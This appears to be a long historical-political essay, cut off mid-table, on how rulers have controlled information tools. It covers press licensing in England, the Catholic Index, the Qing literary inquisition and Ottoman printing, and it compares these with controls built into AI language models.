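# Rulers' control of information tools, from the printing press to AI

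## Why rulers restrict the tools of information

Rulers have often tried to keep power by restricting information tools, the devices and systems people use to produce, copy, send, find or work through information. Since printing with movable type began in Europe around 1450, governments have restricted presses, telegraph lines, radio transmitters, photocopiers and websites. The newest such tool is the language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and companies and governments already decide what these models will answer. Unlike a press, which copies what somebody has written, a model composes a private reply to whoever asks, and people use the reply to think. To judge whether control of these models continues the old practice or changes it, we need to understand why rulers restrict information.

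Rulers restrict the tools of information partly because they dislike bad news about themselves. Guriev and Treisman (2015) formalise this idea in *How Modern Dictators Survive*. In their model, citizens cannot directly observe whether a dictator is competent, so they infer it from their living standards, state propaganda and what an informed elite tells them through independent media. They overthrow a dictator whom they judge incompetent. In another account, people may know what they think of the government but have little idea what their neighbours think.

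### What people know about one another

The mechanism behind this second account comes from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, meaning the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the second person, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51, but the riot then ends with one rioter. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the process settles where F(r) = r. Replacing one person probably matters less in real crowds,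 since Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such changes.

The people in Granovetter's square can see one another. Under a ruler who punishes dissent, people mostly cannot see who else is discontented, and they have to guess. The economist Timur Kuran put that guess at the centre of a theory of revolution. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gave the name preference falsification to the habit of expressing in public a political preference that differs from the one a person holds in private. Each person in the model has a private preference x, between 0 (the government's programme) and 1 (the opposition's), and chooses a public stance y so as to maximise

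V = R(y) + N(y | x).

R is the reward or punishment for taking a public stance, and it improves as more people openly take the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as the public stance, y, moves away from the private preference, x. Kuran leaves out any benefit from changing the government, because one person's stance has almost no effect on that. The choice therefore depends on how large a share of society a person expects to side openly with the opposition. The larger that expected share, the less someone has to dislike the government privately before openly opposing it.

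In one of Kuran's worked cases, the tipping point is 20 percent. If people expect less than a fifth of society (weighted by influence) to back the opposition, even its strongest sympathisers find it too risky to show their support, and open support falls to zero. If something pushes the expectation above a fifth, support climbs until it is unanimous. Private opinion is the same in both outcomes. In another case, 20 percent of the population want the opposition's full programme, but nobody says so. In some societies, no shift in expectations, however large, could start a revolution, because too few people would welcome one. Kuran concludes that growing discontent can make a revolution possible but cannot start it, and that once one is possible, a change in what people believe about each other can start it.

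The most dangerous message for a ruler who is privately unpopular may be one that shows many people, at the same time, how many others agree with them, even if it contains no new criticism. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of shared expectations, since citizens learn from public information both about the regime and about what other citizens know and are likely to do. But where open opponents really are few, publicity helps the ruler, because accurate knowledge of their number keeps everyone else from protesting.

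Kuran's main evidence is that revolutions take people by surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it could succeed, and as late as that December his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Widespread concealment would explain why people with so much at stake misjudged so badly, but ordinary bad intelligence might explain it too. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) extended the argument to the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe and predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. That prediction is hard to test because hidden preferences become visible only after the event.

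Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations held in the East German city of Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, and interpreted them as a cascade in which turnout made hidden information about the regime public. According to the local museum's chronicle, up to 20,000 people marched on October 2, 1989 (Runde Ecke Leipzig, *October 2, 1989*). At least 70,000 marched a week later, when the authorities had to withdraw 8,000 waiting security forces, and 120,000 marched the Monday after that (Runde Ecke Leipzig, *October 9, 1989*). Lohmann argues that the demonstrations then slowly died away because they had less and less new information to reveal.

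In a reply to another of Lohmann's articles, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp objected that the formal model rests on unrealistic assumptions and lacks empirical input. He cited surveys from 1990 that suggest the protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. This survey evidence counts more against the idea that crowds pass on accurate information than against the idea that beliefs about success influence whether people protest. If the protesters were too hopeful when they marched, rulers have reason to fear false beliefs as well as true ones.

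The two accounts imply that censors will remove different things. If the main danger is bad news about the ruler, censors should remove criticism first, but if it is coordination, they should focus on messages with collective-action potential, meaning those that could help people organise. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reported the second pattern on Chinese social media. The danger of coordination also helps explain why revolutionary governments so reliably turn to repression, even though they have just come to power with strong public support. Kuran suggests that their leaders remember how fast the last regime's support disappeared.

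### What the ruler needs to know

Silencing everybody harms the ruler too. In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled below a balcony in Bucharest. He expected cheers, but the crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. Political scientists call this problem the dictator's dilemma, after the economist Ronald Wintrobe's argument that the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about what they think and the more reason the ruler has to feel insecure.

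Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, worked out when this holds. In their model, a popular ruler always receives public displays of support, and an unpopular one receives them with a probability q that rises with repression. Suppose the ruler has a 30 percent chance of being popular before any display. In a mild regime, with q at 0.1, a cheering crowd should raise that estimate to about 81 percent. In a harsh one, with q at 0.9, the same crowd raises it only to about 32 percent, so the cheering is very weak evidence of popularity. Wintrobe's conclusion does not follow in every case, because a heavily repressive ruler also has forces at hand and can easily call them out every time, whether or not they are needed. The ruler most likely to be caught unprepared is one who is probably unpopular and only moderately repressive, and who takes the risk of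 assuming the support is real.

Rulers also need to know what their own officials are doing. Corruption in the provinces slows the economy and reduces the revenue that reaches the central government, and the officials responsible are unlikely to report it. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) uses internal communications between a Chinese monitoring agency and its superiors to show how officials distort what they pass upward about citizens' online complaints. Journalists can bypass such officials. In the formal model in *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014), a regime does best under some conditions by allowing investigative reporting on lower officials, up to a limit that varies with the level of social tension. Without a limit, discontented towns would learn how many others shared their grievance, and in Kuran's theory that knowledge can set off a revolt.

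Such a ruler wants information to reach the government without spreading among citizens, and some governments have tried to arrange this. According to a summary by the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR), Martin Dimitrov's book *Dictatorship and Information* describes how communist regimes used the party, state security and internal journalism to gauge dissent. Communist Czechoslovakia even ran opinion polls. Kuran notes in *Now out of Never* that every issue of the official bulletin reporting the results carried a reminder to researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

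### Where a restriction can act

Most information tools have some uses that a ruler wants and others that the ruler doesn't. A press that prints tax forms can also print pamphlets, so the ruler has to choose what kind of control to apply. Restricting a tool means limiting who may own or use it, whatever they intend to do with it. A government that allows only a few presses has little need to read what they print, but it also stops the printing of almanacs and price lists and gives up the taxes on that business. Economists have modelled this trade-off for the Ottoman Empire. Restricting content leaves the tool in general use but removes particular items, which requires people to read what is produced. Propaganda adds the ruler's own material without removing anything. Guriev and Treisman treat propaganda and censorship as separate ways for a dictator to spend money, alongside buying off the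 elite and equipping the police. With a language model the two are harder to separate, since one change to how the model answers can both remove a fact and supply the official version in its place.

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to written requests. Developers train it by running an enormous body of text through the program and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it carries out requests. The finished numbers are called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. Inference is the running of the trained model to produce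 an answer to each request. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to answer or help. Developers can train a tendency to refuse into the weights, and Liu and colleagues point out that every copy then includes it. Developers can also add filters and instructions around the model at inference, but these apply only to their own service.

The place where a restriction acts is its point of control. There are five.

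| Point of control | Example |
|---|---|
| The tool | A printer must get a licence to own a press. |
| The copy | Customs officers seize a shipment of a banned book. |
| The channel | A ministry orders internet providers to block a website. |
| The receiver | Shops may sell only radio sets fixed to the state's stations. |
| The answer | A developer trains a model to decline questions about a protest. |

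Controls on AI can act at several of these points. A government can keep a model out of the country, which is control of the tool, or block the website that offers it, which is control of the channel. Control of the answer is newer. China's 2023 rules, for instance, require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Unlike a finished book that a customs officer can inspect, an answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, so the controller has to decide in advance how the model will treat requests. Liu and colleagues add that such restrictions govern assistance rather than publication, and so affect ordinary tasks, like drafting and translating, that social media moderation never covered.

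### Scale and intimacy

Scale and intimacy are two useful measures for comparing a press licence with a refusal trained into an AI model. Scale is how many people and kinds of task one decision by a controller affects. Intimacy is how far a control reaches into one person's private exchanges and thinking, where it is tailored to that person and others cannot see it.

A censor who strikes a paragraph from a country's only national newspaper affects every reader. This control is large in scale by number of people but small by range of tasks, since people use a newspaper mostly to follow the news. It is also low in intimacy, because everyone receives the same altered page and readers can talk about what is missing. A police clerk who opens one dissident's letters and holds some back has more intimate control, but over one person. The clerk works inside a private correspondence, with knowledge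 of the person, and the dissident may never learn that a letter existed. But a clerk can read only so many letters in a day. As long as people had to do this work by hand, intimate control took a lot of labor and was hard to apply on a large scale.

The argument for treating AI as new is that it removes this limit. A developer's training decisions reach everyone who uses the model, whether for homework, contracts, medical worries or letters to a landlord. The exchange is also private. Liu and colleagues observe that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who made the request sees a refusal. A model also helps a person frame a question, weigh evidence and word a conclusion. This can be called mediation of reasoning, and newspapers and radio don't do it as directly. It is less clear whether the control is tailored to each person, since a private refusal can be the same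 for every user. Scale and intimacy also don't measure effect, since a steered answer could reach a hundred million people in private without changing their opinions.

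## Printing under licence and the lists of forbidden books, 1450–1800

A hand press was heavy and noisy, and it needed metal type and trained workers, so a ruler could hope to know who had one. A government could then limit the number of presses, or it could require official permission for each text before anyone printed it, which is known as prior licensing. England did both for most of the period from 1557 to 1695. The Catholic Church also approved texts in advance, and it published lists of books that Catholics could not read. In China, where printers had long used carved wooden blocks and needed no press, the Qing emperors punished authors and their families.

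### England's printing guild

Queen Mary I was trying to return England to Catholicism when, in 1557, she and her husband Philip granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers, bookbinders and booksellers. The charter allowed only the Company's members and people with a special grant from the Crown to print in England. It also allowed the Company's officers to search the premises of anyone in the trade and seize or burn illegal books.

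The guild wanted this power to protect its members' income. A member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to print it, so an illegal press threatened that income as well as the queen's religion. Officers searching for heretical books could look for pirated schoolbooks on the same visit. This is delegated enforcement, in which a state has a guild or private firms carry out its censorship and lets them profit from their position. The arrangement cost the Crown very little, and the searchers knew the workshops.

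Elizabeth I, a Protestant, kept her half-sister's arrangement but used it against different books. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) dates the first formal collaboration between the Company and the state to a 1566 decree from the Star Chamber, a royal court of privy councillors and judges that sat without a jury. Another, much stricter decree in 1586 confined printing to London, apart from one press at each of the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. It banned new presses until the number of existing ones had fallen, and it required most books to be approved by the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London. Some of the pressure for the decree came from the Company, whose richer members held royal patents on the best-selling books and were losing money to poorer printers who copied them.

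Two years later a group of Puritans evaded it by printing a series of satires on the bishops under the name Martin Marprelate. They moved their press from house to house and kept printing for most of a year before the authorities caught the printers near Manchester.

The Star Chamber's decree of 1637 limited England to 20 master printers and four type founders. It required a new licence even for reprints and made unauthorised printing punishable by whipping and the pillory. Licensing collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court as its quarrel with Charles I moved towards civil war. The number of surviving titles rose from under a thousand for 1640 to roughly four thousand for 1642. The crisis also gave people much more to argue about, so the end of licensing explains only part of the rise.

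### The order of 1643 and Milton's reply

Parliament soon wanted control back, and the Stationers petitioned for it. The Licensing Order of June 1643 required books to be approved by a licenser appointed by Parliament and entered in the Company's register, and it sent the Company's officers out to search again. The poet John Milton, whose pamphlets favouring divorce had already drawn a complaint from the Company, replied in November 1644 with *Areopagitica*, which he published without a licence.

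Milton first argued that licensing books before publication came from the Inquisition, and that Protestants should be embarrassed to copy it. He then argued that people become good by meeting bad ideas and rejecting them, so a government that keeps such ideas out of print leaves its subjects' virtue untested. He trusted truth to win "in a free and open encounter". Much of the pamphlet is more practical. Milton thought that anyone learned enough to judge other people's books would hate the drudgery, so the job would fall to the ignorant or the greedy. He also argued that the licensing order could not work, because ideas spread through conversation, songs, manuscripts and imported books as well. To be consistent, he wrote, the licensers would have to examine the lutes and guitars in every house.

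Milton opposed licensing before publication but accepted that the authorities could punish harmful books afterwards, and he excluded Catholic works from toleration. In 1651 he himself acted as licenser for a government newspaper. He also suspected that "old patentees and monopolizers" in the book trade had obtained the 1643 licensing order for commercial reasons.

Parliament kept its licensing order despite Milton's *Areopagitica*. His trust in open debate is the best-known part of the pamphlet and probably the easiest to doubt, since a false claim can win when it is popular or well funded. His practical objections lasted better, and fifty years later the House of Commons also objected that licensing had not worked.

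### What the Act of 1662 allowed

After the monarchy returned in 1660, the government blamed the press for the civil war. Deazley quotes Charles II's message to the Commons, which called the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" a great cause of the rebellion. A first bill failed in 1661 because the Commons would not exempt the houses of peers from searches. The second bill contained the exemption and became law in May 1662. Its preamble, in British History Online's *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, gives "reducing and limiting the number of Printing Presses" as the remedy for sedition.

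| Subject | Limit in the Act |
|---|---|
| Master printers | 20, besides the King's Printers and those of the universities |
| Type founders | 4 |
| Presses | 2 for each master printer, or 3 for a past Master or Upper Warden of the Company |
| Apprentices | 1 to 3 for each master, depending on rank in the Company |
| Security | A £300 bond not to print unlicensed books |
| Places | In effect London, Oxford, Cambridge and York |
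| Foreign books | Through the port of London only, unless the Church gave special permission |

In theory, this left the ordinary book trade with little more than 40 presses in all of England. Nobody had to shut down at once, because the Act let the number of master printers fall to 20 as they died or left the trade. After that, the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London filled each vacancy.

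The Act also covered people who never printed anything. A carpenter who built a press, a smith who forged ironwork for one and a landlord who let a room for printing all had to tell the Company first. Anyone who failed to do so forfeited £5, half of it to whoever brought the case. Ironmongers and haberdashers could not sell books. Master printers had to take on unemployed journeymen, because Parliament believed that printers without work were running many of the secret presses. A journeyman who refused the job faced at least three months in prison.

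The senior judges licensed law books, the Secretaries of State licensed history and politics, the Earl Marshal licensed heraldry, and the Archbishop and the Bishop of London licensed nearly everything else. Each licenser kept a copy of the manuscript so that the printer could not change the text after approval. A first offence barred a printer from the trade for three years, and a second barred him for life, with fines, prison or corporal punishment in addition.

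Parliament also wrote many exceptions into the Act. Searchers needed a special royal warrant to enter a peer's house, and the universities kept their own licensing rights. People who had sold books in Westminster Hall before November 1661 could continue to do so. One clause exempted the printer John Streater by name. The Act expired after two years unless Parliament renewed it.

Roger L'Estrange, the royalist appointed Surveyor of the Press in 1663, thought the Company was the wrong body to enforce press controls. A bookseller could make money from a seditious pamphlet as easily as from an almanac, and a guild officer had little reason to ruin a colleague. Deazley reports that L'Estrange blamed printers and booksellers for undermining control. The Act had already reduced the Company's role by letting royal messengers conduct searches too. The combined effort had some effect, as legal newspapers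 shrank to little more than the official *London Gazette*.

### Why licensing lapsed in 1695

The Act lapsed in 1679, and Charles instead issued a proclamation against unlicensed newsbooks. Parliament revived the Act in 1685 and renewed it in 1693. In February 1695 the Commons rejected another renewal without a formal vote. The House of Lords put the Act back into the bill that renewed expiring laws, the Commons sent a list of objections, and on 18 April the Lords agreed to leave it out.

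The objections owed a good deal to the philosopher John Locke. He was a close friend of Edward Clarke, the member of parliament who took the list to the Lords. In 1694 Locke had written Clarke a long criticism of the Act. It mentioned the "liberty to print", but Deazley finds that Locke directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", whose monopoly over ancient Latin authors gave scholars bad editions at high prices. Locke proposed that rights in a book should end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing.

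The Commons likewise wrote mainly about monopoly and restraint of trade. They added that the Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made" and that the ordinary courts could punish treasonable books anyway. The bargain with the Company had let the Crown censor books at little expense, but it also helped to end that censorship. The Company's privileges had made it enemies among readers, scholars and rival booksellers, who could attack the Act without defending sedition.

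Printing spread quickly once the limits ended. A printer set up in Bristol in 1695, and three new London newspapers appeared that year, each publishing several times a week. Norwich had a newspaper by 1701, and London got its first daily, the *Daily Courant*, in 1702. Frequent elections and a long war with France also raised demand for news, but the new presses outside London were a fairly direct result of the limits ending, since the old rules had kept printers out of towns like Bristol and Norwich.

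After licensing ended, authors and printers no longer needed approval before publication, but they could be punished afterwards. Governments still prosecuted people for seditious libel, and from 1712 they taxed newspapers. Officials kept searching for libellous papers under warrants from the Secretary of State until a court ruled against the practice in 1765. The Stationers asked Parliament for a new licensing law. When that failed, they argued for the rights of authors, who would normally sell those rights to a bookseller. This led to the Statute of Anne of 1710, the first copyright act.

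### The Index of Forbidden Books

Milton had seen Catholic censorship for himself in Italy. In *Areopagitica* he recalls visiting Galileo, by then a prisoner of the Inquisition, and hearing Italian scholars complain that nobody there had written anything for years except "flattery and fustian". Economists have recently tried to measure how far the scholars were right.

Catholic censorship of printed books developed gradually. From 1479 popes sent orders about printing to German universities and bishops. After Martin Luther's break with Rome, Catholic authorities began to publish lists of banned books, including the University of Paris in 1544, the University of Louvain in 1546 and the city of Venice in 1549. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion but were banned because their authors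 had left the Church (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, *Freedom of the Press?*, 2018). Printers and booksellers protested, and a milder version with ten general rules followed in 1564. A permanent committee of cardinals, the Congregation of the Index, took charge of the list in 1571, according to Catholic World Report's *When the Church condemned books*.

An author needed the bishop's permission before publishing on religion, and a monk or friar also needed permission from his superiors. The Index dealt with books already in circulation. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) describes its three parts. The first condemned everything that certain heretics had written or would ever write, the second banned particular titles by authors who were still Catholics, and the third covered anonymous works. In Venice, officials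 inspected books at the customs house and in shops, burned the forbidden ones and fined the owners.

Censors altered some books instead of burning them because the books were useful. The history site Not Even Past describes surviving copies of scientific works in which a censor has used a pen to change the names of Conrad Gesner, who wrote on animals, and the physician Leonhart Fuchs into nonsense letters. A Catholic doctor could go on using a Protestant's book without seeing who wrote it. Readers could also apply for licences to own banned works.

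### What Italian scholars stopped writing

To find out how censorship affected scholarship, Blasutto and de la Croix listed people who taught at Italian universities or belonged to Italian academies between 1400 and 1750. They used today's library catalogues to count each person's publications, including later editions, and checked the names against the Index. Over this period, Italy went from far ahead of the rest of Europe in scholarship to well behind it.

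| Period | Italy | France | Great Britain and Ireland | All Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 83 | 77 | 53 |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 87 | 146 | 61 |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 61 | 210 | 59 |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 62 | 137 | 51 |

*Median publications per published scholar, from Blasutto and de la Croix.*

The Church was more likely to ban the work of prominent scholars. Among scholars active in 1470–1539, the median author whose books it later banned had about 1,180 publications, compared with 93 for the whole group. By 1680–1749 the gap had narrowed to about 174 versus 27, and the share of scholars with a banned book had fallen from 11 percent to 5 percent. The Church may have become less strict, or the most talented scholars may have stopped writing things it would ban.

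The model that Blasutto and de la Croix built is meant to capture the second possibility. It divides books into compliant and revolutionary ones. Each generation reads μ books, of which a share m is revolutionary, keeps the best of each kind and adds ideas of its own. If k_R and k_C measure the average usefulness of the two kinds of knowledge, and ν is the contribution of new ideas, then without censorship

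k_R(t+1) = (1 + ν) × μ(t+1) × m(t) × k_R(t)

k_C(t+1) = (1 + ν) × μ(t+1) × [1 − m(t)] × k_C(t).

An author could offer a revolutionary book or a compliant one, and printers print whichever is more valuable. Censorship removes a fraction β of the revolutionary books, so the next generation has fewer of them to learn from. The revolutionary books it could offer are therefore weaker, and more printers choose compliant ones. That leaves even fewer revolutionary books for the generation after.

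The value of β that best fits the Italian data is 18 percent. Setting β to zero, which removes censorship from the model, raises the share of revolutionary authors in 1680–1749 from 29 to 62 percent and the average logarithm of publications per scholar from 4.2 to 6.0. The 43 percent increase in this average is the study's main result, and other versions of the model give increases of 27 to 59 percent. Measured from the uncensored level, the loss is about 30 percent. Both the 43 and 30 percent figures are changes in the logarithm, where a difference of 1.8 means roughly six times as many publications for a typical scholar.

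About half of the effect comes from people moving to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, a gifted Roman mathematician born in 1619, gave up mathematics for canon law and became an authority on it. He may have had other reasons, but his move fits the pattern the model predicts on a large scale. Such self-censorship is hard to see in the records of the Index because books that were never written do not appear there.

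We can't observe Italy without the Index, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. The model does pass some checks. When Blasutto and de la Croix start it at a lower level of knowledge and remove censorship, it roughly reproduces Britain's rise past Italy. They also find that Italy's falling income explains much less of the decline than censorship does. If income per head had held steady, the average logarithm would have been 12 percent higher. But war, plague and fear of the Inquisition also affected Italian scholars in this period, and the estimate for censorship could include any damage from them that the model fails to separate out, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its exact size.

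### Did the bans reach the printers?

To test whether printers obeyed the lists of forbidden books, Becker and colleagues matched 2,118 authors from sixteenth-century indexes to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each index, they compared how often printers in the surrounding cities published the listed authors before and after it appeared. They used unlisted authors as a comparison group to account for any general rise or fall in printing.

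The bans worked in most places. In the team's 2023 draft, the Paris index lowered the chance of a listed author appearing in print in a given city and decade by 1.5 percentage points, or 23 percent. A footnote in the same draft still gives a fall of more than two thirds in the number of books, so the size of the effect is unsettled. The indexes of Louvain, Venice and Parma had clear effects. The Portuguese index had no detectable effect and the Spanish one only a small effect, probably because the Inquisition had frightened Spanish printers away from such authors long before the list came out.

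Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert (2022) report in *The unintended consequences of censorship* that cities near the place that issued an index complied with it more than cities further away. Compliance was also stronger where many of the surrounding towns had saints' names, which they used as a rough sign of religious feeling. Some printers may have obeyed because they agreed with the Church.

Cities that obeyed the bans seem to have suffered for it. The same article uses the birthplaces and places of death of notable Germans to find that cities which went on printing forbidden authors attracted more of these people, and it suggests that the newcomers then helped the cities to grow faster. The first result is an association, since thinkers may have liked these tolerant cities for other reasons. The second is weaker still, and the abstract of the 2023 draft no longer mentions it. That abstract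 keeps the finding about famous people, now with data from across Europe.

Venice censored very little until 1547, then began to censor more under papal pressure. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, compares Venetian printers that had specialised in risky books with those that had not. Blasutto and de la Croix cite it as evidence that censorship reduced publication and that the damage lasted.

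### The Qing literary inquisition

The Qing emperors, who came from Manchuria and had conquered China in the seventeenth century, watched for any hint that they were foreign usurpers. Between 1661 and 1788 their officials prosecuted scholars for disloyal writing, sometimes over a single phrase. From the 1770s the Qianlong Emperor combined these prosecutions with a huge scholarly project, for which officials collected books from all over the empire to compile an imperial library, the Siku Quanshu. The compilers included about 3,460 works in full and listed nearly 6,800 others by title. Officials destroyed almost 3,000 more that they judged hostile to the Manchus.

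The economists Melanie Meng Xue and Mark Koyama have studied the local effects of the prosecutions by comparing affected prefectures with unaffected ones, before and after a case. In *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, Xue and Koyama (2019) estimate that exposure to persecution reduced the number of local charities in an average prefecture by 38 percent. They also find that people in the affected areas are less trusting today. An earlier version, Xue and Koyama (2017), also reports lower political engagement and poorer local public services. In *The Literary Inquisition*, Koyama and Xue (2015) find that fewer people sat the civil service examinations after the prosecutions, and that literacy in affected areas was still lower in the 1982 census.

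These results bear more directly on rulers' power than the European ones do. Charities brought educated people together outside the government, and a population that has lost the habit of cooperating should find it harder to organise a revolt. Xue and Koyama (2018) argue that repression can prolong autocratic rule in this way. In Kuran's terms, people who distrust their neighbours will also expect less support if they speak out. But a decline in charities does not show that the dynasty became more secure. In the 1850s the Qing faced the Taiping rebellion, one of the bloodiest civil wars in history. Any effect on trust today would also have had to persist through that war, the revolution of 1911 and decades of Communist rule.

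These studies measure lost knowledge much better than entrenched power, because economists can count books, scholars and migrants in surviving records but cannot count revolts that never happened. In England, press licensing did not keep two kings secure. Charles I had the strict decree of 1637 but was at war with Parliament by 1642, and James II lost his throne in 1688 while the Licensing Act was in force. The Index may have helped keep Italy Catholic, but the Inquisition and the Italian princes also did, and none of these studies separates their effects on loyalty to the Church.

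### Ways round the controls

Control of printing protected rulers so poorly partly because it stopped at the border. Galileo, forbidden to publish in Italy, sent his last great book to Leiden, where a Dutch firm printed it in 1638. Becker and colleagues cite older historical work according to which the Paris index moved business from Paris to Lyon and other provincial towns, where the theologians of Paris had little influence, and to Holland. Most of the German states and France never accepted the index of 1564. In eighteenth-century France, publishers in Switzerland and the Netherlands supplied banned works of philosophy and scandal to smugglers, who carried them across the border in unbound sheets.

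Powerful people could also shield books from these controls. A search party in London could not simply walk into a duke's house. In Paris, Malesherbes, the official in charge of the book trade from 1750, gave unofficial permission to books he could not openly approve. When the government ordered the seizure of the papers for the *Encyclopédie*, a major reference work of the French Enlightenment, he warned its editor and hid the papers in his own house.

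### Print in the service of the state

Most rulers needed printing and were unwilling to give it up entirely. A king who wanted the same law, prayer and tax form in every town could get them far more cheaply from a press than from copyists. England's government used print to put one prayer book into every parish from 1549. The Act of 1662 exempted statutes and royal proclamations from entry in the Stationers' register and protected the exclusive right to print blank bills and legal forms. The papacy also used print in its efforts to unify doctrine, texts and rites, according to the University of Oregon's exhibition page *Catholic Reformation*. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, who held a licence, published more than forty editions of one approved prayer book. The Ottoman government, which allowed hardly any printing in Arabic script before the 1720s, went without most of these benefits.

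These examples show governments using the press to standardise what people read, though they don't measure how much power it added.

Official printing could spread the very claims it was meant to refute. In 1728 a minor scholar in Hunan, Zeng Jing, tried to start a rebellion after reading the anti-Manchu writings of Lü Liuliang, who was long dead. The Yongzheng Emperor pardoned Zeng, printed the accusations against himself together with his replies and Zeng's confession, and ordered schools throughout the empire to teach from the book. His son, the Qianlong Emperor, took the throne in 1735, had Zeng executed and recalled the book, which had carried the rumours about his father into every district in China.

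## The Ottoman Empire and the printing press

The Ottoman Empire, which ruled Anatolia, the Balkans and most of the Arab lands, had printers in its capital, Istanbul, from 1493. For more than two centuries they printed mainly in Hebrew, Armenian and Greek letters, while Muslims went on copying books by hand. The empire is still the usual example of a government that kept the press out altogether, unlike England, the papacy and the Qing emperors, who tried to control printing that was already widespread. Three economists have used Muslims' late adoption of printing to explain when a ruler gains from suppressing a technology, but historians have come to doubt that any sultan banned printing.

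### Who printed in Istanbul

David and Samuel ibn Nahmias, brothers who had come with the Jewish refugees from Spain, printed a code of Jewish law in Istanbul in December 1493. Titleman estimates in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* that the city's presses printed about 800 works in Hebrew characters. An Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627.

These presses seem to have needed no licence. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, knows of no permission for any of them in the archives or in the books they printed. Officials intervened when somebody complained. In January 1628 the janissaries, the sultan's infantry, destroyed the Greek press, which was about to print a tract against the Jesuits, after Jesuit missionaries persuaded the court that the press was hostile to Islam. In 1701 the government closed an Armenian press that printed Catholic books but left other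 Armenian presses alone.

Printing in Arabic script came later. A Christian bishop printed Arabic religious books in Aleppo from 1706 to 1711. In Istanbul, İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, and his partner Said Efendi asked Sultan Ahmed III for permission to print in Turkish, then written in Arabic letters. The empire's chief religious official ruled that printing was lawful and useful, provided that educated people checked the proofs. The sultan's decree of 1727 let the partners print dictionaries and books on subjects such as history, medicine and astronomy, but excluded Islamic law, theology, the traditions of the Prophet and commentary on the Quran. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) reproduces an English translation of the decree, in which the exclusion appears as part of the partners' own request. Sabev considers it an open question whether they wanted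 to print religious books.

Müteferrika's first book, a two-volume dictionary, appeared in 1729. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, counts sixteen books from Müteferrika's press, totaling about 10,000 copies, and only eight more titles printed in Istanbul between his death in the 1740s and 1800. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles by 1500.

This chronology has at least one small exception. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents receipts for the poll tax on non-Muslims, printed from blocks in the 1690s. The government may have ordered them, or they may be forgeries.

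### When a ruler gains from a ban

*The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) argues that the sultans restricted the press to protect their revenue. In its model, a ruler taxes what society produces, and people pay more when they consider the ruler legitimate. The ruler therefore depends on those who can persuade or frighten people into paying, such as clergy, local notables and soldiers. A new technology can make society richer while weakening the groups the ruler depends on.

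Let S₀ be society's output without the technology, and let θ be the degree to which people use it, from 1 (no use) up to θ*, the use that makes society richest. Output is then S₀θ. The ruler's share, after evasion and corruption, is β₀e^(γθ). The number γ is positive if using the technology strengthens the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. Multiplying output by the ruler's share gives revenue:

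R(θ) = β₀S₀θe^(γθ).

To find the level of use that suits the ruler best, differentiate with respect to θ:

dR/dθ = β₀S₀e^(γθ)(1 + γθ).

Everything in front of the last bracket is positive, so more use brings in more revenue as long as 1 + γθ is above zero. This gives three outcomes:

- If γ > −1/θ*, the bracket stays positive all the way up to θ*, and the ruler allows free use. This covers some technologies that damage the ruler's legitimacy slightly, because a smaller share of a much larger output is still worth more.
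- If γ lies between −1 and −1/θ*, revenue rises at first and then falls. It peaks where 1 + γθ = 0, so the ruler caps use at θ = −1/γ.
- If γ < −1, revenue falls from the start, and the ruler bans the technology.

Suppose that full use of a technology would triple output, so that θ* = 3 and −1/θ* is about −0.33.

| γ | Revenue at θ = 1 | Revenue at θ = 2 | Revenue at θ = 3 | Ruler's best choice |
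|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.82 | 1.34 | 1.65 | Free use |
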